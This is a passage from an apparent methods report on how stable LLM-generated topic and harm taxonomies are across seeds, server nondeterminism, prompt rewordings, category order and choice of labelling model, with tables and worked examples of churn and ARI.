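*TriTopic* (Egger, 2026) reports an ARI of about 0.72 between runs of standard programs, but has no table showing which texts or programs produced it. Its detailed results instead show how much each program's match to known labels varied over three seeds. For BERTopic, the standard deviation was only 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two runs can match the known labels equally well and still disagree with each other, for example if one confuses fraud with identity theft and the other confuses harassment with hate speech.

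An older method, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), works from word counts. It treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities, and it usually starts from a random guess. *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts* (2026) fitted LDA with three seeds and got 13, 19 and 20 topics above a minimum size. The overall correlation under study stayed between 0.869 and 0.884, so a stable summary statistic is poor evidence that the individual topics are stable. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) points out that LDA's results also depend on how strong the topics in the texts are.

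Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable on the same software, but it only selects one of the possible results. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, refitted its LDA model with five more seeds and reported that matched topics had an average word overlap of only about 0.34. The paper therefore ties its theme labels to the grouping from seed 42.

### Sampled names

If a labelling model names the same cluster "fraud" with probability 0.9 and "scams" with probability 0.1, two runs will give it the same name 82% of the time. In a taxonomy with twenty such categories, all twenty names match in only about 2% of pairs of runs. A good matching rule will treat synonyms as equivalent, but the difference can matter if a later step uses the names to merge categories.

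*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how often exact repeats of a prompt gave different text. At temperature 0.7, almost every run of both models tested gave a new answer. At temperature zero, where a model should always take the highest-scoring word, the number of distinct answers was still about 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for the smaller llama3.1-8b.

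Lower temperatures reduce variation, but they can also hide how close two labels are in probability. If a labelling model gives "fraud" a probability of 0.51 and "deception" 0.49, it should write "fraud" every time at temperature zero, so the name would look perfectly stable even though "deception" was almost as likely. *GYROval* (2026) cites a related warning from Miller that a lower temperature may move the variance elsewhere or introduce bias.

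### Hosted models at temperature zero

Most labelling models run on a company's servers, where identical requests can get different answers even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces this mainly to how busy the server is.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in one batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The user can't see or control who else is sending requests.

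These rounding differences are usually tiny, but they can decide a near-tie between two words. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a significant effect on word probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible one on probabilities near 0 or 1. An obvious category name should therefore stay the same across runs, while a close choice between "fraud" and "deception" could change.

To test the explanation, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed the model, and in a separate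 test a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Teams that run their own labelling model can apply this fix, unlike customers of a hosted service. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for the temperature setting, says results at zero "will not be fully deterministic". Some newer models don't offer the setting, and Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it, according to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models.

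A team could record "temperature 0" in good faith when the setting had no effect, which would make its methods section misleading. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own service rejects a temperature setting for its reasoning models, while the same request succeeds through OpenRouter. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model accepts the setting, but the setting has no effect.

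Short answers vary less than long ones. Atil, Chittams and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Stability*, ran multiple-choice questions five times at temperature zero with fixed seeds. For GPT-4o, a median of 3% of questions got identical text in all five runs, but 90% got the same answer. Longer outputs were less stable on both measures. The models are old and the tasks weren't categorisation, but the pattern suggests that choosing a category from a fixed list should be more stable than writing a whole taxonomy. Reasoning models may be less stable because, as *M-GATE* (2026) notes, an early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning.

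### How small differences grow

Later steps can turn a minor difference into a large one. For example, a cluster might contain 200 attacks about writing fake bank messages. In a rerun, five borderline attacks about posing as police officers join it, and some of them are among the examples given to the labelling model. The model then names the cluster "impersonating trusted institutions" instead of "writing fake bank messages". At the next level, it places the cluster under "identity deception" instead of "financial fraud". More than 200 attacks now have a different top-level category because five changed cluster.

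Merging can also remove differences between runs. If the model puts both versions of the cluster under "fraud", the top level stays the same. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a pipeline increases or reduces early variation.

A method that makes more model calls tends to have a higher risk of giving different results when rerun. If each of eleven calls has a 95% chance of giving an equivalent output, and the chances are independent, all eleven do so about 57% of the time. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, a clustering method with fewer model calls generally varied less over five reruns than a method with more.

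### Eight models and the same customer feedback

*Same Feedback, Different Answer*, by Viraj Bagal, Raviraja Ganta and Prabhath Chellingi, measured the combined effect of these sources of chance in frontier models. The texts were anonymised customer-support comments from one private system. The researchers asked each model for the top five reasons customers gave feedback, the top three problems they had, and their main feature requests. Each model received summaries of all the comments in one call and had to form its own themes.

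The researchers requested ten runs per question from eight models. The providers offer no comparable temperature setting, so the researchers used each provider's defaults and didn't set seeds. Differences between runs can therefore come from both deliberate sampling and any variation in the servers. With 100 comments and a matching threshold of 0.82, theme churn was high for every model.

| Model | Valid answers out of 30 | Mean theme churn |
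|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29 | 0.616 |
| GLM 5.2 | 27 | 0.657 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 0.669 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 0.706 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 28 | 0.715 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14 | 0.817 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29 | 0.854 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30 | 0.877 |

Two lists of five themes share about two themes at a churn of 0.616, and fewer than one on average at 0.877. The ranking of the models is less certain than the general level of churn, because GLM, Opus and Qwen each gave fewer than nine valid answers to at least one question.

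The researchers then gave Fable 5 larger collections. In a fresh set of runs, its churn was 0.552 with 100 comments, 0.623 with 1,000 and 0.726 with 5,000. This is weak evidence of a steady rise, because the 95% intervals for the two smaller collections overlap (0.487–0.616 and 0.534–0.712). The model had also scored 0.616 on the same 100 comments in the first experiment, so repeating the experiment changed its churn almost as much as adding 900 comments.

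The result for 5,000 comments is even less certain. Each call contained about 744,000 tokens, and only three of the five requested runs per question gave a valid answer. The interval runs from 0.197 to 1.000, so churn could be well below the level for 100 comments. A red team with tens of thousands of attacks can't conclude from this that a larger collection makes its categories less stable.

### Asking for consistency and splitting the work

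Bagal and colleagues tried three system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the question) with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 comments. The first contained only the task and the output format. The second told the model to work upwards from individual comments. The third asked directly for consistency, with standard labels, stable boundaries, no overlap between themes and fixed rules for breaking ties.

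The consistency prompt had the lowest churn, but it still averaged 0.803 across the two ways of running the model described below. It was also the only prompt with enough valid answers for the next comparison. The prompt tells the model to use stable boundaries but doesn't include the boundaries it drew last time.

The researchers used that prompt to compare a single call with a hierarchy in which ten calls each analysed 100 comments and an eleventh combined their answers. They also tested an agent that looked up themes and comment counts in a stored taxonomy.

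| Question | One call | Ten workers and a final call | Stored taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for feedback | 0.756 | 0.689 | 0.000 |
| Customer problems | 0.719 | 0.904 | 0.185 |
| Feature requests | 0.820 | 0.931 | 0.126 |
| Mean theme churn | 0.765 | 0.841 | 0.104 |

The hierarchy's higher mean churn fits the idea that extra steps enlarge small differences, but the individual questions give mixed support. The intervals for one call and for the hierarchy are clearly separate only for feature requests, and the hierarchy had lower churn for the reasons behind feedback. Splitting a collection of attacks among several workers therefore does not reliably reduce instability, though it does not necessarily make every result worse.

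The stored taxonomy reduced churn by 86% compared with one call. The system had fixed its themes and assigned comments to them before anyone asked a question, and the researchers never rebuilt the taxonomy. The experiment therefore shows that looking up saved categories is repeatable, but not that the system would generate the same categories again from the same comments. The researchers acknowledge that a rebuild could bring the instability back.

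The remaining churn arose even though the categories stayed fixed, because the agent was still choosing which themes to report. If every answer to the question about problems listed three themes, a churn of 0.185 means about one replaced theme in every two pairs of runs. A red team that freezes its taxonomy could see the same effect if it asks a model for the "top harms" each month.

### How much of the churn is wording

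Some of the measured churn may come from themes that returned under a different name, so Bagal and colleagues recalculated Fable 5's scores at other matching thresholds.

| Comments | Threshold 0.76 | Threshold 0.82 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.357 | 0.552 | 0.812 |
| 1,000 | 0.439 | 0.623 | 0.814 |
| 5,000 | 0.667 | 0.726 | 0.889 |

With 100 comments, loosening the threshold from 0.82 to 0.76 removes about a third of the churn. The extra matches could be synonyms or related themes that a reader would keep apart, and a person would have to judge the pairs to tell which. More than a third of the themes still have no match at the loosest threshold. The apparent effect of collection size also depends on the threshold. From 100 to 5,000 comments, churn rises by 0.31 at a threshold of 0.76 but by only 0.08 at 0.90, where it is already close to the maximum.

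The stored taxonomy was more stable at every threshold, with a churn of at most 0.148. Its advantage in repeated lookups therefore doesn't depend on setting the threshold at 0.82.

### A reasoning taxonomy that mostly came back

*Your thoughts tell who you are* reported a much more stable result in its five-seed test. The researchers used Llama 3.3 as the labelling model, at temperature 0.6, to generate five taxonomies of the features that distinguish two models' reasoning about computer code. The five taxonomies contained 93 features in total.

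The researchers used an algorithm similar to HDBSCAN to sort the features into 17 groups by the meaning of their names and definitions, then checked the groups by hand. Eleven groups appeared in at least four of the five runs. Of the other six, three appeared in three runs, two in two runs and one in a single run.

If all eleven of the most common groups appeared in exactly four runs, two runs would share on average 7.7 of about 11.6 groups, which is a churn of roughly 0.34. If all eleven appeared in every run, the churn would be about 0.12. As a rough comparison, both are well below the 0.552 that Fable 5 scored on customer feedback with 100 comments.

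The grouping probably makes the features look more stable than they were. A run had about 18 features, but these appeared in at most 14 groups on average. The algorithm either put some features from the same run into one group or left some out. In the first case, the groups are broader than the distinctions the labelling model made.

The method also corrects itself in a way most taxonomy pipelines don't, by using its features to guess which model wrote a piece of reasoning and having the labelling model propose new features when the guess is wrong. The process stops after twenty rounds without a change, or when it reaches a limit on the training examples. During the first five updates, many features appeared in only one or two runs. After the sixth, most had appeared in four runs, because the extra rounds gave each run time to find features the others had already found.

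Pipelines that generate harm categories usually have no similar test to reveal a missing category. The experiment also covers only one pair of models and one set of questions, so it shows that a generated taxonomy can be fairly stable, but not that harm taxonomies usually are.

### Posts about QAnon

*Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (Doan, Russo and De Francisci Morales, 2026) has the most relevant subject matter. It examines how belief in QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, affects families and friendships, using 12,747 posts from a support forum for believers' relatives and friends. Before choosing a method, the researchers ran three candidate methods three times each with 50 topics and compared the resulting groupings of posts.

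BERTopic had an ARI of 0.873, a method in which gpt-4o-mini generated the topics had 0.533, and LDA had 0.135. The gap between BERTopic and the model-based method is consistent with the idea that more text generation brings more variation. It may also exist because the model-based topics overlapped much more, which makes a post more likely to switch between them. They scored 0.09 for diversity, against 0.70 for BERTopic.

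LDA's score may be low partly because the ARI requires one topic per post, while LDA describes each post as a mixture of topics. If a post is 40% about the pandemic and 38% about a family argument, a small change between runs can switch its main topic. Such mixtures are likely in posts that tell a long personal story and in long red-team conversations that combine several harms.

The high BERTopic score should also be interpreted cautiously, because the paper doesn't explain how the ARI calculation treated any texts left without a topic. If two runs leave out the same 35% of texts and an analyst counts these as one group, the ARI is about 0.93 even when the runs sort the remaining texts into 50 equal topics at random. This is an extreme case, and nothing suggests that it happened here.

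The 0.873 also doesn't apply to the researchers' final taxonomy, for which the paper reports no stability figure. To build it, they retuned BERTopic and applied it to sentences, which produced 461 topics and left out 35.3% of the sentences. They then filtered and merged the topics using a language model and their own judgement. Posts about harm are closer to harm reports than customer feedback is, but people describing a relative's behaviour write differently from people trying to break a model, so the 0.873 may not hold for attacks.

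### Why the results differ

A churn of 0.6 and an ARI of 0.87 don't necessarily conflict, because they describe different outputs. The customer-feedback models wrote short ranked lists, while BERTopic grouped a whole collection. A ranked list can change even if the categories underneath it don't. For example, if there are ten equally large categories and each run reports five of them at random, two runs share 2.5 on average, which gives an average churn of 0.5, even though the full grouping is the same in both runs and has an ARI of 1.

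This probably explains only part of the high churn in the customer-feedback study. The agent with the stored taxonomy also had to choose which themes to report, and its mean churn was only 0.104. But it could look up exact counts, while the other systems had to form and count their themes at the same time, so their rankings could vary more near the cutoff.

The number of categories also affects stability, but broader categories aren't always more stable. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) varied LDA's seed at several topic counts and found that the seed mattered most with 5 topics and least with 200. With 5 topics, a single merger can move a large share of the texts. But the study compared the overall pattern of relations between items and didn't track individual topics. A 200-topic model could keep that pattern while losing a small topic that a safety team needs.

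Matching rules account for some of the remaining gap. The reasoning study put about five features into each group on average, while the customer-feedback study required one-to-one matches between short names. At the customer-feedback study's loosest matching threshold, Fable 5's churn on 100 comments falls to 0.357, close to the upper estimate of 0.34 for the reasoning taxonomy. The two studies used different embedding models, so the closeness may be a coincidence. None of the three studies reports both theme churn and an ARI for the same runs. Reporting both would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures.

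## Rewording the prompt and changing what it asks for

A new seed leaves the instructions to the model unchanged, but when the prompt changes, a team has to work out whether it has reworded its question or asked a different one. For example, an attack that requests a fake bank message to trick a pensioner belongs under "older people" if the team asks for categories by victim, "impersonation" if by method, and "fraud" if by legal offence. The three taxonomies could all be correct even if they agreed no better than chance.

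A paraphrase changes the words of a prompt but not the set of correct answers. The same taxonomies are correct for "Group these attacks by the harm they could cause" and "Sort these attacks according to the harm that could result." If the results for these two prompts differ more than they would if one prompt were rerun, the pipeline is at fault. But if a taxonomy can be right for one prompt and wrong for another, the prompts are different questions, so it is not a fault for them to produce different categories.

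### Small edits that change the question

Replacing "harm" with "risk" can change what the prompt asks for, because a risk also involves how likely the damage is. A taxonomy of risks has more reason than a taxonomy of harms to separate poisonings that anyone could carry out from those that need a laboratory. Many people use the two words interchangeably, so a team that needs one meaning should define it in the prompt.

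Asking for "actionable" categories changes the categories more, because what counts as actionable depends on who will act. An engineer who maintains a filter can act on "requests disguised as fiction", while a policy team can act on "election fraud". If the prompt doesn't name the reader, the model may write for a different one each time the prompt is run.

Requiring a fixed number of categories also changes what the prompt asks for. *SFT-TA* (2025), which used language models to find themes in text, told its model to generate exactly 12 themes. This makes every list the same length, which removes one source of variation in the themes. But if the texts fall naturally into nine groups, the model has to make three extra splits, and it may make different ones each time.

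Changing the example categories in a prompt can either reword the prompt or change what it asks for. *TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a language model writes topics after seeing a few examples. When the examples changed from "Trade Policies" and "Agricultural Policies" to "Trade" and "Agriculture", the model's topic changed from "Social Security Policies" to "Social Security", which differs only in the style of the label. In another test, the new examples changed how narrow a topic should be. When the examples under "Music & Performing Arts" changed from "Music" and "Performing Arts" to "Albums" and "Songs", the model's subtopics for engineering changed from "Civil & Transportation Engineering" and "Electrical Engineering" to "Road & Highway Systems" and "Microwave Technology".

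Two similar prompts can set different tasks, and repeating each one won't reveal the difference. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave language models the same table of gene measurements with two similar prompts, one stressing statistical significance and the other the size of the effect. The models chose different genes under the two prompts, even where repeated runs of each prompt gave highly stable results. A red team could likewise get the same categories ten times in a row without noticing that one word in its prompt determined what counted as important.

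A model can also produce categories that don't answer the analyst's question. Pham and colleagues applied their system to more than 16,000 Reddit replies about what had helped formerly suicidal people through dark times. Experts had sorted the replies into 24 categories of reasons for living. Some of the system's 14 categories matched these. Others, such as "Social alienation" and "Loss of a loved one", fit the texts but described people's circumstances instead of their reasons for living. Harm reports create the same difficulty, since they often contain more about the person's situation than about the harm.

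### The Prompt Stability Score

In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025) propose a way to test paraphrases. The analyst starts with a prompt, a set of texts and a fixed list of labels. The model first labels the texts many times with the original prompt, to measure how well the labels agree across repeats. The researchers used up to 500 texts and 30 repeats for each task.

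To measure agreement between prompts, a paraphrasing program then rewrites the prompt, and the model labels the texts again with each version. The researchers generated ten versions at each of 25 temperature settings and ran every version three times. As the temperature rises, the versions move further from the original and eventually become garbled. The last part of the prompt, which sets the permitted answers, stays the same in every version.

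Both scores use Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement *D*ₒ with the disagreement *D*ₑ expected by chance:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

Suppose two versions of a prompt sort ten attacks into fraud and harassment. They agree that five are fraud and three are harassment but disagree on the other two, so *D*ₒ is 0.2. Of the 20 labels, 12 are fraud and 8 are harassment, so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 12 × 8 / (20 × 19), or 0.505. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.505, or 0.60, although the versions agree on 80% of the attacks. Barrie and colleagues advise investigating scores below 0.8 but don't set a minimum acceptable score.

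They tested twelve labelling tasks, mainly with GPT-3.5. Agreement between repeated runs of the original prompt was above 0.8 for most tasks. Agreement between prompts generally fell as the paraphrases moved further from the original, and for some tasks it fell quickly even among close paraphrases. These tasks tended to have a vaguely defined label or texts with too little information. In one, the model had to guess a person's vote from a profile that left out party and ideology. A newer OpenAI model was more stable on other difficult tasks but about as unstable on this one.

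Some of the instability came from the format of the answers. In a task with numbered categories, the model sometimes wrote a sentence saying the text was about the environment instead of the number 40. The scores rose when the researchers removed such answers. A team that skips this step could mistake a formatting problem for disagreement about the categories.

An automatic paraphraser can also change the question by accident. In one prompt, the question is whether a party manifesto is left-wing or right-wing on economic issues. If a paraphrase drops the word "economic", different labels are reasonable, and a low score doesn't show a fault. Someone has to read the paraphrases to tell whether the meaning changed. The researchers inspected those that scored below 0.8 and found that many had kept the original meaning.

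The full set of tests produced about 3.1 million labels for roughly $158. A 2% sample cost about $3 and showed the same basic pattern for most tasks, so a red team could cheaply check the definitions in a finished taxonomy.

The score covers only how the model applies the labels it is given, not how it invents labels. Suppose a list contains fraud, harassment and privacy but has no category for animal abuse. If the model puts the animal-abuse attacks under harassment for every paraphrase of the prompt, alpha is 1 even though a category is missing.

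### From given labels to invented ones

*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) tested paraphrases with more recent models. GPT-5.4 wrote three versions of a prompt for rating how exposed work tasks are to automation, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated 1,000 tasks with each. The simple label, exposed or not exposed, matched the original for 84.3% to 88.7% of tasks. On the finer scale, 96% to 98% of ratings were within one level of the original. Harm categories usually aren't ordered, so if an attack's label changes from fraud to harassment, the two labels can't be counted as close.

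The three paraphrases agreed even more closely with one another, with 99.8% of tasks within one level. This may be because GPT-5.4 changed the original in a similar way each time. If so, paraphrases from a single model would cover too narrow a range of wordings to show how much wording matters.

How much the labels change also depends on the kind of edit. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), replacing words with synonyms shifted the labels by about 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Turning verbs into nouns shifted them by 16.5 points, and restructuring clauses produced labels that differed from those for the other phrasings by 8 to 28 points. A team that tests only synonyms may conclude too early that its prompt is stable.

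Researchers have measured these effects much less often for categories that a model invents. *Prompt Engineering for Large Language Model-assisted Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2025), a review of 12 studies, notes that minor changes in wording can greatly alter the number and quality of themes. That is a reason to expect an effect on harm categories, but not an estimate of its size. The three prompts in *Same Feedback, Different Answer* don't show how much rewording matters either, because they gave the model different instructions.

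A proper test would run each paraphrase several times and calculate theme churn within and between wordings. If churn averages 0.55 between runs of the same wording and 0.60 between runs of different wordings, rewording has added only 0.05. A team that ran each wording once would attribute the full 0.60 to the prompt.

### TopicGPT's robustness tests

The tests in *TopicGPT* more closely resemble generating a harm taxonomy because the model invents the topics. The system gives GPT-4 one document at a time and the topics written so far. The model either assigns the document to an existing topic or adds a new one. Pham and colleagues generated topics from 1,000 summaries of US congressional bills. A second model then assigned 15,242 other bills to the topics, and the researchers compared these assignments with those from the original run.

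| Change from the original run | Topics | ARI with the original run | Lowest possible theme churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical rerun) | 79 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Different sample of bills | 73 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Same bills in shuffled order | 118 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Three more example topics | 123 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Prompts written for Wikipedia articles | 147 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

The last column follows from the number of topics alone, because the longer list's surplus topics can't find a partner.

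Pham and colleagues describe the system as stable, partly because most of the changed runs matched human labels about as well as the original did. The ARI with those labels was 0.42 for the original and 0.39 or 0.40 for three of the changed runs, though it fell to 0.33 with the extra examples. But these scores measure recovery of the human labels, not agreement between runs, which fell from 0.92 after a plain rerun to about 0.6 after a change. A team that wanted the same categories each month would have reason to worry about that drop.

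None of these changes was a pure paraphrase. The Wikipedia prompts contained different examples, and extra examples can change how specific the topics should be. Shuffling the bills and drawing a new sample lowered the ARI by about as much without changing the instructions. This suggests that the particular change may matter less than its effect on the early topics, which are then shown to the model for the rest of the run. The evidence for this explanation is weak because there is only one result for each change.

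Finer topics explain part of the drop, because splitting a topic lowers the ARI even when every piece falls within the original topic. They can't explain all of it, since the new sample produced 73 topics, close to the original 79, and still scored only 0.61. The models date from 2023 and the texts are formal summaries, so the figures don't carry over to attacks. But any pipeline that shows the model its earlier categories could have the same weakness.

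### Why the first clusters matter

Brady and Islam (2025), in *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs*, assign topics to clusters instead of single documents. They collected political advertisements from the month before the 2024 US election, and HDBSCAN sorted 4,510 of them into 73 clusters. For each cluster, a small language model received five typical advertisements and the list of topics so far, and answered yes or no to whether an existing topic fitted. If none did, it wrote a new topic of at most three words. The 73 clusters produced 15 topics.

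The researchers processed the clusters in order of their HDBSCAN numbers, which are arbitrary. They list the untested effect of this order as a limitation.

Suppose a model is given three clusters of attacks: fake bank messages that steal passwords, fake dating profiles that get money from victims, and fake profiles that humiliate a classmate. When asked to name each cluster, it writes "financial fraud", "romance scams" and "impersonation". When asked whether each name fits each cluster, it always accepts "impersonation" for all three, "financial fraud" for the bank and dating clusters, and "romance scams" only for the dating cluster.

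| Step | Bank, dating, classmate | Classmate, dating, bank |
|---|---|---|
| First cluster | Adds "financial fraud" | Adds "impersonation" |
| Second cluster | Accepts "financial fraud" | Accepts "impersonation" |
| Last cluster | Adds "impersonation" | Accepts "impersonation" |
| Finished taxonomy | Financial fraud, impersonation | Impersonation |

The attacks, clusters and judgements are the same in both columns, but only one taxonomy has a category for fraud. The six possible orders give four different taxonomies, each with one to three categories. Changing the order also changed what the taxonomy describes, because fraud is a harm and impersonation is a method. A prompt that asked specifically for harms might prevent this by ruling out "impersonation" as an answer.

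Brady and Islam's pipeline ends with a second pass, in which the model assigns every cluster to a topic from the complete list. This pass can correct an early assignment, but it can't add a category missing from the list. The final topics are uneven in scope and sometimes overlap. "Economy" covers 15 clusters and "sewer sale" covers one, while "voting", "voting rights" and "election integrity" are separate topics. Order dependence could cause these problems, but so could the small model or the clustering.

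A shared list has the advantage of discouraging the model from writing a new synonym for every cluster. In a small test, Brady and Islam compared this approach with naming each cluster independently. Two annotators each judged labels for the same ten advertisements and preferred the shared-list label in 12 of 20 judgements and the independent label in 5, but the average ratings were almost equal, at 2.8 and 2.7 out of 5.

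A new seed can also affect the categories through cluster order, because a different UMAP layout may change how HDBSCAN numbers the clusters. A team can separate the effect of order from the seed's other effects by keeping the clusters fixed and shuffling only their order. The nearest published result is the shuffled run in *TopicGPT*.

### How fine the categories should be

An analyst can change the question without editing the prompt by adjusting the clustering until the categories have a convenient size. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) give an unusually clear account of this. They sorted 1,309 system prompts by topic with LLooM, a tool that combines a language model with clustering. The default settings either left too much material unclustered or produced clusters that were too broad, so the researchers varied them, aiming for less than 15% unclustered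 material and between 60 and 100 clusters.

One of these settings, epsilon, is a distance below which HDBSCAN stops splitting a cluster. Neumann and colleagues used 0.18 for large collections and 0.3 for smaller ones. Suppose a cluster of attacks would split into fake bank messages and fake invoices at a distance of 0.25. An epsilon of 0.18 would produce two categories, while 0.3 would produce one, which the labelling model might call "fraud". The attacks are the same in both cases, and either result could be useful.

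The researchers ran the tool with three questions, about what the AI system is, what it does and what constrains it. The runs produced 80, 71 and 89 concepts. All three counts fall within the target range, so they reflect the researchers' choice of range as well as the content of the prompts. The differences between the three lists don't count as instability, because the questions were different.

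The team then grouped the 240 concepts by hand into seven topics. An earlier manual reading of 41 prompts had also produced seven themes, but the lists differ. The theme of identity and capabilities became two topics, and "behavioural control" no longer had its own topic. Comparing only the totals would miss both changes. The questions for the tool also included the earlier themes, so the overlap between the two lists isn't independent confirmation.

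Analysts can request a level of detail in the prompt instead. *Large Language Models Offer an Alternative to the Traditional Approach* (2024) used example topics to show the model how broad its answers should be, because the model had produced separate topics such as "vaccine side effect" and "serious side effect". *Addressing Topic Granularity and Hallucination in Large Language Models for Topic Modelling* (Mu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) found that such prompts improved the topics but that models didn't always keep to the requested level.

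The added guidance could also create false topics. Mu and colleagues asked models to find topics about hard disks in a text on another subject, and to report if there were none. The models sometimes answered "Harddisks" anyway. A red team that gives "animal abuse" as an example in its prompt might find a rare category that other runs miss, or get a category that its attacks don't support. The team can tell which happened by reading the attacks under that name.

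Merging topics has the opposite risk of losing a valid one. Pham and colleagues offer an optional step that combines similar topics and removes those the model rarely generated. It reduced the 79 topics for the congressional bills to 24 and removed nearly all the duplicates, but it also removed "Culture", a subject that human coders had assigned to 23 of the 32,661 bills.

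## Changing the labelling model

Most teams eventually have to replace their labelling model, because companies retire old models and newer ones usually work better. If the categories change at the same time, the team can't easily tell whether attackers have started doing something new or the new model draws its categories differently. Some teams run several models, hoping that a harm category every model finds is really in the attacks. The value of that agreement depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

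### Five models rebuild eight taxonomies

*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* is the broadest comparison of labelling models. The researchers collected eight taxonomies that software researchers had built by hand, on subjects such as errors in AI-written code and unreliable build files. They then had five models rebuild each taxonomy from the same bug reports, code or discussions.

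The researchers ran each model in two pipelines. In TnT-LLM, the model summarises every text, writes a list of categories and revises the list batch by batch. CLIMB turns the texts into embeddings, groups them with *k*-means, and uses the model to name the groups and arrange them in levels. The researchers gave both pipelines the number of levels and categories in the human taxonomy. A team sorting new attacks wouldn't have these numbers, so its models could differ more in how finely they divide the attacks.

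The main score was coverage, the share of human categories that the generated taxonomy contains at least approximately. Three language models also sorted the texts into the categories of each finished taxonomy, and the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the models agreed at the most detailed level.

| Labelling model | Coverage, TnT-LLM | Coverage, CLIMB | Annotator agreement, TnT-LLM | Annotator agreement, CLIMB |
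|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.898 | 0.854 | 0.599 | 0.557 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.881 | 0.823 | 0.647 | 0.489 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.894 | 0.813 | 0.567 | 0.498 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.874 | 0.782 | 0.621 | 0.586 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.882 | 0.770 | 0.583 | 0.524 |

Coverage varied little between models in TnT-LLM, from 0.874 to 0.898, and more in CLIMB, from 0.770 to 0.854. The larger spread in CLIMB is slightly surprising, because all five models used the same embeddings and probably named much the same clusters. Changing the model can therefore change the category names even when the clusters stay the same.

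The models rank differently on annotator agreement. Annotators applied Gemini's taxonomies most consistently in TnT-LLM and least consistently in CLIMB. Llama had the lowest coverage in TnT-LLM but the second-highest agreement. A team could easily pick the wrong labelling model if it relies on one score or on results from another pipeline.

The human-written taxonomies scored 0.585 for agreement, about the same as many of the generated ones. But the annotators were GPT-5.2, Gemini and DeepSeek, which had also written some of the taxonomies. Their agreement shows that models apply the definitions similarly, but human reviewers might not.

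Overlapping categories lower agreement, as happened with a build that failed because a connection timed out. A CLIMB taxonomy had both "Network Dependency Failures" and "Remote Dependency Connection Flakiness", and the annotators split between them. A TnT-LLM taxonomy had a single category for network and timeout errors, and all three annotators chose it. A harm taxonomy with separate categories for "online fraud" and "deceptive messages" would split annotators in the same way.

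Overlap also varied more between labelling models than name clarity did. The researchers suggest that models make different decisions about when to split or merge a concept. Clear, sensible names are therefore weak evidence that another model would have drawn the same boundaries.

### Equal coverage, different taxonomies

Suppose a safety team has a list of ten known harms. One model finds all of them except animal abuse, and another finds all except self-harm, so each has a coverage of 0.9. Each model also adds five categories that aren't on the list, and none of these additions match across the two models. Each taxonomy then has fourteen categories, eight of which appear in both, so the theme churn is 0.43.

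Coverage ignores added categories, which were sometimes numerous in the software study. In TnT-LLM, GPT-5.2's taxonomies were on average 1.91 times the size of the human ones, while Gemini's were 0.97 times. For a human taxonomy with 100 categories, these ratios would give 191 and 97 categories, so the churn between the two models would be at least 0.33, even though their coverage differed by only 0.017.

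Much of the excess probably comes from one dataset of discussions about quantum software. The human taxonomy for it has four levels and 92 categories, but TnT-LLM produced 307 categories on average. Most of the other datasets have two levels, and the pipeline stayed much closer to the requested size on them. A team that wants a deep harm taxonomy has more reason to worry about the choice of model than one that wants a short list.

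### Model differences and rerun differences

Some of the difference between two models is variation that either would show between its own runs. To measure this, the researchers reran all five models five times on their smallest dataset, 81 reports about inconsistent results from code-checking tools. In TnT-LLM, the gap between a model's best and worst coverage ranged from 0.032 for GPT-5.2 to 0.158 for DeepSeek. In CLIMB, it ranged from 0.027 for Llama to 0.105 for Gemini.

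All five TnT-LLM gaps are larger than the 0.024 gap between the best and worst models in the main comparison. This doesn't yet show that the choice of model matters less than chance, because the main scores are averages over eight datasets, and averaging cancels some of the chance variation.

As a rough correction, if coverage varied as much on every dataset as it did on the smallest, averaging over eight datasets would shrink the gaps between reruns by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The mean rerun gap for TnT-LLM would fall from 0.082 to 0.029, so chance alone could account for the gap of 0.024 between models. For CLIMB, the mean rerun gap would fall from 0.060 to 0.021, a quarter of the 0.084 gap between models. The choice of model therefore seems to affect coverage in CLIMB, but the study provides no clear evidence that it does in TnT-LLM.

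This estimate could easily be off. The smallest dataset has only six human categories, so gaining or losing one changes the score a lot. Larger datasets may vary less.

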